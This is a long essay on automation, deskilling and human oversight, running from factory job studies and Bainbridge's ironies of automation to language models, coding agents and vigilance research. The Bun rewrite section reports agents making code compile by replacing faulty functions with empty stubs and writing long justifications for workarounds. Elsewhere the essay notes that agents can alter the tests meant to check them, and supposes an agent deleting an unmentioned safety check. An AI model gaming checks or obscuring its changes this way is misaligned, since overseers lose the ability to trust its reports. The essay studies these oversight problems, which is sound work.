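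The answer also depends on when the job is studied. The labour arbitrator Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, observed that a new automatic line at first demands more skill than the old one, because somebody has to catch faults before the equipment produces a lot of scrap or wrecks itself. Once the line runs smoothly, the job no longer requires the extra skill. A study done in the first months and one done a few years later could therefore report opposite results about the same job. Unterberger also thought that a job tends to need more skill if the operator must step in when something goes wrong, and less if the machine corrects itself or shuts itself off and the operator only has to call someone.

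### From the shop floor to the control room

The sociologist Robert Blauner was more hopeful about the most automated plants. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. He argued that work loses its meaning as industry moves from craft to the assembly line, and regains some of it in continuous-process plants, where oil or chemicals flow through closed pipes and vessels. A chemical operator watches over a whole process and takes responsibility for it, instead of repeating one motion all day.

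Braverman used Blauner's own evidence to argue against him. Blauner conceded that chemical operators do not need to know anything about chemical processes, and he quoted a refinery executive who called them "only watchmen". One operator complained that his supervisor seemed to think chimps could do the job. Braverman added that new measuring devices at a coal-tar distillery in Lyons had cut the time needed to train a good distiller from about six months to three weeks. He also noted that in 1971 the best-paid class of American chemical operators earned less on average than the worst-paid class of maintenance mechanics.

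The pay figures are weaker evidence than the training time. Joan Woodward, who studied British factories, thought process operators were skilled at absorbing a great deal of information and acting on it continuously, but that employers had no category for this skill and so hired them as semi-skilled. Braverman doubted this, because employers usually value mental skills above manual ones. Yet several of the firms Woodward studied struggled to find good enough people at the wage they offered, which suggests the job demanded more skill than its grade implied.

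Adler and Borys later tested Blauner's predicted reversal using data on American manufacturing in 1980. They found that moving from the assembly line to continuous process was associated with the same kinds of change in work as moving from small batches to the assembly line. Among workers who were neither managers nor professionals, jobs in process industries had less craft content than jobs on assembly lines. This is evidence against a return to craft, though Blauner's main subject was how workers experience their work, which job ratings barely measure.

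In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff wrote that a computer automates work when it does what a person used to do, and "informates" work when it also produces information about the process that people did not have before. She studied pulp mills where operators had judged the pulp by touch and smell. After the mills installed computer controls, the operators sat in a control room and read figures from screens. They now needed what Zuboff called intellective skill, which meant inferring from the numbers what was happening in a vat they could not see and noticing when a reading made no sense.

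Managers often denied operators the authority to act on these inferences. According to Zuboff, the managers' position had rested partly on knowing more than the operators, and the screens threatened that advantage. A manager could also buy the same system just to employ fewer people, and ignore what the remaining operators might learn from it.

Unterberger had met this problem in a pulp mill a generation earlier, though his account slightly alters the facts. On his first visit, he met a bleaching operator who worked on the mill floor, where steam sometimes made it impossible to see and the stench drove both men into a side room. The operator tested the mash, adjusted the flow and temperature of the water, and added chemicals. When Unterberger returned, the same man was sitting in a white shirt in an air-conditioned control room full of dials. He now watched six machines, whereas each operator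 used to run two. If a reading went out of range, he could slow or stop the process from the control room, and he had to notify his supervisor or the repair staff. He was forbidden to go down and turn a valve, even when he knew from experience which valve needed turning.

The man had lost none of his skill, but the job no longer let him use it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he kept much of his epistemic access and lost most of his causal power. The union wanted the new job to earn more points for responsibility, since he now looked after the whole group of machines. The company replied that it should earn fewer, because a person who cannot prevent damage is hardly responsible for it. Unterberger concluded that the company was now paying mainly for attentiveness, which its points system did not measure. He suspected that the operator had to keep records mostly so that he would stay attentive,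 since the instruments already recorded the same information.

### How researchers measured skill

The mill's points system gave a large weight to skill, so automation lowered the value of the job. Under the system common in the steel industry, which gave over half the weight to responsibility and less than a quarter to skill, the job might have gone up a grade. The results of larger-scale research also depended heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

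Kenneth Spenner reviewed the large statistical studies in 1983. According to Adler's summary of the review, the average skill content of individual occupations had stayed level or risen slightly, and changes in the mix of jobs had raised the skill of the workforce as a whole by considerably more. None of the statistical studies found a general decline. Adler also cites a collection of 197 case studies published between 1940 and 1985, which were more divided, some supporting Braverman and others not. He suggests that case studies tend to be done while managers are trying to simplify jobs, and miss what happens over the following decades.

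But most of the statistical studies recorded how jobs changed over time without measuring technology, and machines were only one possible cause of the changes. Adler and Borys found only one exception among the studies of technology in a later review by Spenner, a survey of American workers led by Eva Mueller in the late 1960s. Among roughly two hundred people who had kept the same job for five years while their machines changed, 53 per cent said the job now took more skill and 7 per cent said it took less. Nearly half also reported more influence over their own work. These figures are probably too favourable, because an employer who simplifies a job is more likely to replace the person in it, and the sample excludes anyone who was replaced.

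Paul Attewell's *What Is Skill?* (1990) attributed part of the difficulty to different meanings of the word "skill". Some researchers treat skill as a real quantity that a rating or a test can measure. Others hold that "skilled" often describes an occupation that has kept outsiders out. A third group points out that even everyday activities look extraordinarily complex when described in detail.

Adler and Borys treated skill as productive ability and measured it by wages. They linked the 1980 census records of 20.3 million manufacturing employees to government ratings of each occupation's demands and to the value of equipment per worker in each industry. Jobs in the more mechanised industries required more complex thinking and more dealing with people, but less manual dexterity and craft. To combine these differences into one measure, they estimated how much employers pay for each ability,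 after allowing for unions, the share of women in the occupation and the industry's profits. Weighted this way, the gains in skill slightly outweighed the losses.

The effect was small, the data came from a single year, and the ratings did not capture responsibility well. Wages are also a debatable measure of skill. Outside management, jobs with more craft content paid less once the researchers held the other abilities constant, which would oddly make craft a negative skill. The largest disagreement was about autonomy. Braverman's followers count a worker's freedom to decide as part of skill, and they assumed that it rises and falls with the complexity of the work. If a job comes to require harder thinking but leaves the worker less freedom to act on it, as the pulp operator's might have, they will call it deskilled, even though it may count as upgraded in a study based on wages.

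Adler gave a reason to expect automation to keep raising the demands on workers. Engineers automate the simple functions first, and the functions that are hard to automate tend to be hard for people too. In 1990 he wrote that the intellectual, social and creative parts of skilled work were well beyond the most advanced technology. Language models have overturned that premise, because a model can now draft a diagnosis and the physician may only have to enter it in the record.

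### A language model in customer support

The best-known field study of a language model's effect on skill is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners by text chat. A typical conversation took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

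The tool was built on a GPT model from OpenAI. Its developer trained it further on the company's past conversations, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. It then monitored live chats and suggested replies or technical documents, which only the agent could see. Agents could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When the tool had too little training data for a situation, it suggested nothing.

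The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because places on the compulsory training session were scarce and it had bought a limited number of licences. This allowed the researchers to compare agents who had the tool with others who did not have it yet. Their basic equation is

y<sub>it</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + βAI<sub>it</sub> + γX<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

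Here y<sub>it</sub> is the number of problems that agent i resolved per hour in month t. The term δ<sub>t</sub> accounts for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, α<sub>i</sub> accounts for the agent's usual productivity, and X<sub>it</sub> is time in the job. AI<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the agent had the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the tool's effect. The method assumes that productivity in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Managers chose who got the tool first, and the agents they chose were already somewhat more productive than those who never got it. The equation corrects for that difference if it was constant, but not if the chosen agents were already improving faster.

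Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents, and those with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little or no speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones, which suggests that they were adopting habits the model had learned from the best agents, such as how to phrase a reply or what to ask first.

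Measured by training time, the tool made this a less skilled job, since a beginner could reach the old standard in a third of the time. But as Adler points out, training time also falls when people learn faster, and then the worker ends up just as able. Outages help separate the two explanations, because agents should have returned to their old performance during them if the tool had merely done the hard part of the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents still did better during outages than before they had the tool. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely.

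So the agents had apparently learned something, but keen learners may also be the people who follow advice most closely, which would exaggerate the tool's part in it. An outage is also a better test of whether agents can still handle ordinary chats on their own than of whether they could spot a bad suggestion while the tool is running. Experiments in which people study with a language model and then work without it measure learning more directly.

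Other occupations show a similar levelling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of taxi drivers in which software other than a language model suggested where to look for customers and cut search time by 5 per cent, with the largest gains among the less skilled. They also cite an experiment in which management consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities and could do worse on tasks outside them. Kevin Crowston and Francesco Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (2025), describe levelling as a common result, but argue that the effect on skill depends on what the person still does. Someone who has to write good prompts and then evaluate and edit the output can develop new skills, while someone who passes the output along needs fewer than before. The support agents wrote no prompts, and neither does the physician whose screen shows a finished draft, so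 any new skill has to come from judging and editing the text.

The study offers little guidance on the mix of jobs because it covers one company and has no data on wages, total hiring or the kind of people hired. The company might respond to better beginners by employing more of them or replacing them with a stronger system. The 2020 GPT model in the study was also far weaker than those now on sale.

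It is harder to tell from the results how much discretion the agents exercised. Formally, they had full discretion, since nothing reached a customer unless they sent it. Their bonuses, typically 20 to 40 per cent of their pay, usually depended on how many chats they handled and what share they resolved. Agents followed the suggestions more over time, particularly agents who had been sceptical at first. An agent might do this because she has judged the suggestions to be good, because accepting them is quicker, or because she has stopped reading them carefully. All three would raise the number of problems resolved per hour.

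The best agents also came to follow the tool more closely, even though it made their conversations slightly worse. The company decided whose conversations counted as good, and the model offered approximations of them to every agent, including those who had written the originals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if those agents write fewer replies of their own, later versions of the model will have less to learn from when customers bring a new problem.

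## How work is divided between person and machine, and what is left for the person

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a support tool that suggested replies and left human agents to send them. The company could instead have had the model send replies unaided, or had it show agents only the relevant technical documents. Human-factors researchers have looked for a principled way to make such choices since the 1950s and still disagree about whether one exists.

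### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed the strengths of people and machines to help decide which functions each should perform. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the Fitts list breaks a job into functions and gives each one to whichever does it better.

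The list is simple and captures a real regularity, since engineers do tend to hand over a function once a machine performs it better. But what belongs in each column changes as machines improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives what amounts to a new list, in which people keep the advantage in staying reliable over long tasks, solving unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples and doing physical work. Many of the test results behind it are from 2023 to 2025 and are already out of date. In 2023, people scored 92 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that people find simple, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 per cent. Later systems scored substantially higher. A designer who divides a job by such a list may have to divide it again a year later.

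Fitts and his colleagues also saw that if people mostly watched automatic machines, some of them would still have to make intelligent decisions and act fast when a machine broke down. Dividing tasks by a list could not remove this difficulty.

### Ten levels and four stages

Computers that could run a process continuously made it harder to divide work into whole tasks. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a person gives a computer goals and instructions. The computer controls the process through its own sensors and motors, while the person watches, steps in when necessary and issues new instructions. Unterberger's pulp operator in his control room was a supervisor in this sense. So is a developer who tells a coding agent (a language model that carries out many programming steps by itself) what to build.

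In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, defined ten levels of how much of a decision a computer could take over. The table lists the levels in simplified wording, each with an example from the use of language models.

| Level | What the computer does | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The physician makes the diagnosis with the model switched off |
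| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The model lists every disease that fits the symptoms |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The model lists the three likeliest diseases |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The model drafts one diagnosis, and the physician enters her own |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A coding agent asks before it runs a command |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | An agent sends an e-mail after ten minutes unless the user cancels it |
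| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | An agent edits files and reports the changes |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | An agent edits files and keeps a log for anyone who opens it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | An agent reports only the changes it classes as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | An agent runs with no reports and no way to stop it |

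The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for an inattentive operator. If she is out of the room, the system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. She has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power at both levels, but at level 6 she loses it if she does not notice in time.

A machine can also help at different points in a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The hospital's software might fetch the patient's notes and results by itself, work out what they suggest, propose one diagnosis, and leave the treatment entirely to the physician.

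Automating the early stages can determine the outcome of the later ones. Suppose the hospital lets the model summarise records but forbids it to suggest a diagnosis. The choice of diagnosis is then at level 1, and the physician appears to have full control of it. But if the summary omits a drug the patient is taking, she makes that choice from incomplete information.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, asked what automation leaves for the operator to do. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from cockpits. Her paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. According to Strauch (2017), in a tribute that borrows her title, the finding that operators' errors had helped cause the accident led managers, designers and regulators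 to call for systems without operators. Bainbridge explained why removing operators would not work as intended. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation. But designers make errors too, and operators have to deal with the results. Operators also have to do "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks weren't chosen to form a sensible job, and the operator may get little help in doing them.

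The operator is usually left with two kinds of task. She monitors the automatic system, and when it goes wrong she takes over or calls someone who can. Taking over requires skill at the work the machine has been doing for her. An experienced operator can move the output of a process smoothly to a new value in a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects too far, and sets the output swinging around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner again. If the output then swings, she may be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own overcorrection.

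The operator usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, so ordinary actions may not be enough. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Operators need more than skill with the controls, because they have to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge argued that people acquire usable knowledge of a process by controlling it and seeing the results, and remember little of what they only hear in a classroom. Most supervisors of her day had been manual operators, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations would not have that experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do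 this.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that people cannot watch for rare events for long, so an automatic alarm has to detect them. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm itself failed. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, as Unterberger suspected was happening at the pulp mill, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

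Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who must monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If a designer can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in a general way whether the result seems acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, in which case the operator has no sound basis for accepting one and rejecting another.

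The resulting job is boring and carries great responsibility, and it gives the operator no chance to acquire the skills it demands. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She ended her main argument by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

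Bainbridge reasoned from a small number of studies and from experience of industry, so her paper is better evidence of how control could fail than of how often it does. The claim about the impossible task applies only to checking a decision while the computer is making it. People can often check a result afterwards in another way, even if they could never have produced it themselves. For example, a physician who would not have thought of a rare infection can still send a sample to the laboratory to test for it.

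Language models make a machine's decisions even harder to check. An engineer with enough time could compare a decision by Bainbridge's computer with its written rules, but a language model has no such rules. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. A language model's mistakes are also hard to notice when they are well written.

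### Taking advice from a computer

Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without people in them. She therefore discussed arrangements in which the computer helps a person who still does the work. She had doubts about one such arrangement, decision support.

An operator who merely carries out a computer's instructions is acting as a transducer, a device that turns one kind of signal into another, and the computer could operate a more reliable one. If the computer gives advice instead, she still reacts more slowly and her actions fit together less well than if she had worked them out herself. She also gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

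Advice may not save any effort either. Bainbridge cites a study by Arye Ephrath in which the system performed worse with the computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her source was a conference talk, so the evidence is weak, but the result fits the physician's choice well. The physician can reach her own diagnosis first and then compare it with the draft, which takes extra time, or she can start from the draft and save time by skipping some of the thinking that would have let her judge it.

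Bainbridge recommended that when an operator has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace the operator can follow, even if they are less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement lies. The reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis may not meet this requirement, because the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect what actually drove its behaviour, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A physician could find every step sound and still not know why the model produced that diagnosis.

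Bainbridge also speculated that an excellent display could hinder the operator's learning. People remember material better when they have to think about its meaning. If a screen shows the state of the plant so clearly that the operator doesn't have to think, the operator may learn little about how the plant works. Similarly, physicians whose hospitals give them a model's summary in place of the notes might learn less about their patients.

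### Objections to dividing work by lists and levels

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the idea behind the Fitts list, whose two columns, "men are better at" and "machines are better at", are abbreviated in their title. Such a list treats person and machine as interchangeable parts, so that a machine can take over one function while the rest of the job stays the same. Dekker and Woods reply that automation transforms what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines. The physician who receives drafts, for example, gives up writing the diagnosis but takes on the new task of questioning one. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

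Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and said this was why levels should be chosen carefully. In their method, the designer proposes a level for each stage and estimates its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. The designer also considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, then revises the levels. Dekker and Woods's objection is therefore stronger against a bare list of levels than against this method.

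But the method depends on good predictions, and these are disputed. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models treat the operator mainly as someone who processes information, and their predictions often differ from what researchers observe in real settings. Both sides want more research on the problems facing designers of working systems and less on artificial laboratory tasks.

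Other critics object to a single scale because it implies that every increase in automation reduces human control. The machine tools at TRW are a counterexample. They rank high on the scale, but their override dials left the operators considerable control.

The scales are easier to defend as a vocabulary for design. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model must decide whether physicians see the model's draft before forming their own view, and whether signing it also orders the treatment. If the hospital has to state the level of automation at each stage, it must answer these questions before the system is running, and physicians can object. This use is more modest than the one Parasuraman and colleagues intended, since they offered "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate.

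Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's argument to her own field. Since Fitts, they say, human factors has compared people with machines, judged people too variable, and tried to reduce this variability with training, procedures, design and automation. Yet systems mostly work because people vary what they do to make up for what the designers failed to imagine. In one study they cite, anaesthetists and technicians had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen.

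Their other main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training to fly it, but the aircraft contained software that could push the nose down. The pilots did not know about the software, so they could hardly adapt to it, and two of the aircraft crashed.

Hollnagel and Dekker show that operators need room to improvise, but the same variability also leads operators to miss warnings and press the wrong buttons, and they give no rule for predicting which will happen. The need to improvise still counts against arrangements that let a person only approve or reject. When John Glavin's tape skipped a step at Westinghouse, he could put it in himself. If he had been limited to approving or rejecting, he could only have stopped the machine.

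### Where language models fit on the scale

In real use, unlike in the table's examples, the level can change within a single conversation. A physician might ask a model what could cause a patient's rash, which is level 2 or 3. She then asks which cause is most likely, which is level 4, and has the model write a referral and send it once she approves, which is level 5. No designer chose how the work was divided between her and the model at any of these steps.

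The history of the field in *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes adaptive automation, in which the division of work shifts during the work. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment of this kind by Yee-Yeen Chu and William Rouse. The computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling manually, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. The experimenters could test the effects of this rule because it was fixed, whereas a chatbot user makes up the rule as she goes along, so nobody can test it beforehand.

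Her choice of rule is also hard to predict. Bainbridge quotes Wallace Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer assign most of the tasks when there was little to do, and overrode it much more often when there was a lot. One might expect people to rely on the machine more when they are busy.

With agents, the level depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a developer approves a plan, and the agent then makes two hundred edits to carry it out and reports them. The plan was at level 5 and the edits were at level 7. If one of the edits deletes a safety check that the plan didn't mention, the developer has not approved that deletion, despite having approved the work. The scale also assigns the same level to a developer who studies each request and one who clicks "yes" without reading, because it describes only who has permission, not how they use it.

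### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted. They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with it, broke large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves.

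They rarely watched the agent at work. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. When they caught an agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

The developers did most of their checking after the agent had written the code, and how much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found the agent's code slow to read because they had not written it. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

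The developers used shortcuts to keep up. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries of the changes, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and "they looked legit". Reading the code gave him little of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because he could not tell good Go from bad.

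Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews cannot measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which made monitoring easier to skip. Agents now work for much longer at a time, so a developer who checks only at the end has far more to review.

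Developers do not want to be asked for approval more often, even though that would seem to be the obvious remedy. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting a coding agent's freedom, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened.

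Frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue, in which people have to approve so many steps that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues think agents are especially likely to cause it because the user is also the overseer, the same conflict of roles that the physician has. To judge a request properly, the user would need to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and think through what the next step might damage.

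Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals from tired users could make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. If they count an approval as a success, training will favour whatever gets approved, including confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then approve less carefully, even though no developer intended this. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and support it with indirect evidence, such as findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Much of the evidence for the fatigue itself is self-reported.

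One objection they consider is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The shortcuts described in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest that users do adapt, but largely by checking less. If agents asked for authorisation less often, users could give each request more attention, but somebody would have to decide in advance which actions an agent may take without asking.

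### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives enough figures to work out what a complete human review would have required.

The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The change that Sumner merged after 11 days added 1,009,272 lines. Suppose he had done nothing but read for ten hours a day, which makes 110 hours or 6,600 minutes:

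- to read each new line once, he would have needed a pace of 1,009,272 ÷ 6,600 ≈ 153 lines a minute;
- at a more careful pace of, say, 300 lines an hour, he would have covered 110 × 300 = 33,000 lines, about 3 per cent of the total;
- to read all of it at that pace, he would have needed 1,009,272 ÷ 300 ≈ 3,364 hours, or about 420 eight-hour days.

He would also have had to read the original to judge a translation. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of their work would have taken him more than four hours to read. Approving their work piece by piece would have been no more practical, because they saved 6,502 separate sets of changes, or about one a minute for ten hours a day.

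Sumner put his effort into the process that produced the code. He and Claude, Anthropic's language model, spent about three hours working out how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and he read through the resulting guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. About 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others reviewed the changes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

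Sumner read the agents' output for signs of trouble and, when he found some, usually changed the instructions and left the code to the agents. Once, when he told them to make the program compile, they did so by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

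The strongest check came from Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run against the new program just as they had against the old one, and they made more than a million individual checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. He confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped. He also compared a good deal of the old and new code himself before merging the change.

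Some errors still got through. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked and then broke, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code did some necessary work inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether a condition holds. The Rust code looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of assertion from the finished product, which therefore did not do the work, although the version developers use for testing ran correctly. In another, an agent had temporarily set a limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048, and large projects reached it.

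Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in a good result. A count of known regressions also leaves out any that nobody has found. Some outside evidence suggests that the program works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

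Sumner had control because he had authority over the method, had tests that did not depend on the agents' account of their work, and could refuse to merge it. He also knew what the program should do because he had written its first version. The task suited this kind of control unusually well, since the old program defined the right answer in almost every case.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a harder case. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and help with notes. She could not have judged the code even with time to read it. She kept control of the points where the agents' work would have lasting effects. She approved plans, decided which lessons went into the agents' permanent rulebook, tried out new features in a private copy of the system,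 and authorised every release. The agents had no access to the practice's real data.

This worked well for features she could see and try, but less well for backups and audits, where she depended on other software to report whether they were working. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. One monitor classified long jobs as broken and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted the practice's operations. Bainbridge had asked who notices when the alarm system fails. Here it was the operator, who learned to recreate a fault on purpose to check whether its test would detect it.

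Ferris and Bonilla compare the situation with the arrival of FORTRAN in the 1950s, when programmers began to let a compiler produce the machine code they had written by hand. As reading all of it became impractical, they came to rely on standard tests and mathematical proofs that the compiler was correct. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A compiler translates a precise text, while an agent has to guess what an imprecise request means and may be able to alter the tests meant to check it.

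The physician has less to rely on than either of them. Bun's tests could show within hours that a translation was wrong, but a wrong diagnosis may come to light weeks later in another department, and she has no original to compare it with. If the hospital gives her more than four minutes, she can still order a test whose result does not depend on the model and delay any irreversible treatment until the result arrives.

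## Why people miss errors when they monitor or take advice

Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew they were skimming. People also miss a machine's errors when they think they are paying attention, and psychologists have described three ways this happens. In vigilance loss, someone watching for a rare event gets worse at noticing it as time passes. In complacency, people check a machine too little after it has worked well for a long time. In automation bias, people rely on a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence themselves. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

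All of these could happen in the emergency department.

| Failure | What the person sees | What the person does | What the person misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance loss | A heart monitor that has shown nothing unusual for an hour | Keeps watching it | A brief change of rhythm |
| Complacency | A dispensing machine that has been right for months | Gets on with other work and seldom opens a packet | A wrong dose |
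| Automation bias, omission | A draft with no warning about the patient's drugs | Assumes there is no problem and does not read the drug list | A dangerous combination |
| Automation bias, commission | A draft diagnosis of pneumonia | Signs it without opening the scan, or explains away what doesn't fit | A clot in the lung |

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force needed to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began missing some. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a plain dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps, and they had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they caught fewer of these double steps after about half an hour. Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement.

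Someone who misses a signal may have failed to perceive it, or may have seen something and decided not to report it. Raja Parasuraman separated these explanations in 1979. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, a set of research notes, he found that people became less able to perceive signals only when events came quickly and the task taxed their memory. In other tasks, they mostly became more reluctant to report signals.

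Lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting trouble after 10 to 30 minutes of watching, whatever their experience, although experienced ones still did better than novices, according to a University of Chichester account of Sharpe's research. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Even if that claim is too strong, a single lapse at the wrong moment is enough for someone monitoring a system to miss an error.

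Vigilance loss describes well what could happen to someone who supervises an agent through hours of uneventful work. It fits the physician less well, because each patient brings a new draft that she has to act on. She is seldom waiting for something to happen, and her difficulty is that she has a lot of other work to do.

### When a machine has long worked well

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while a program monitored for malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every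 ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using a program with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring the system was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied, so fatigue from watching cannot be the main explanation. The people using the program with constant reliability had apparently moved their attention to the steering and the fuel.

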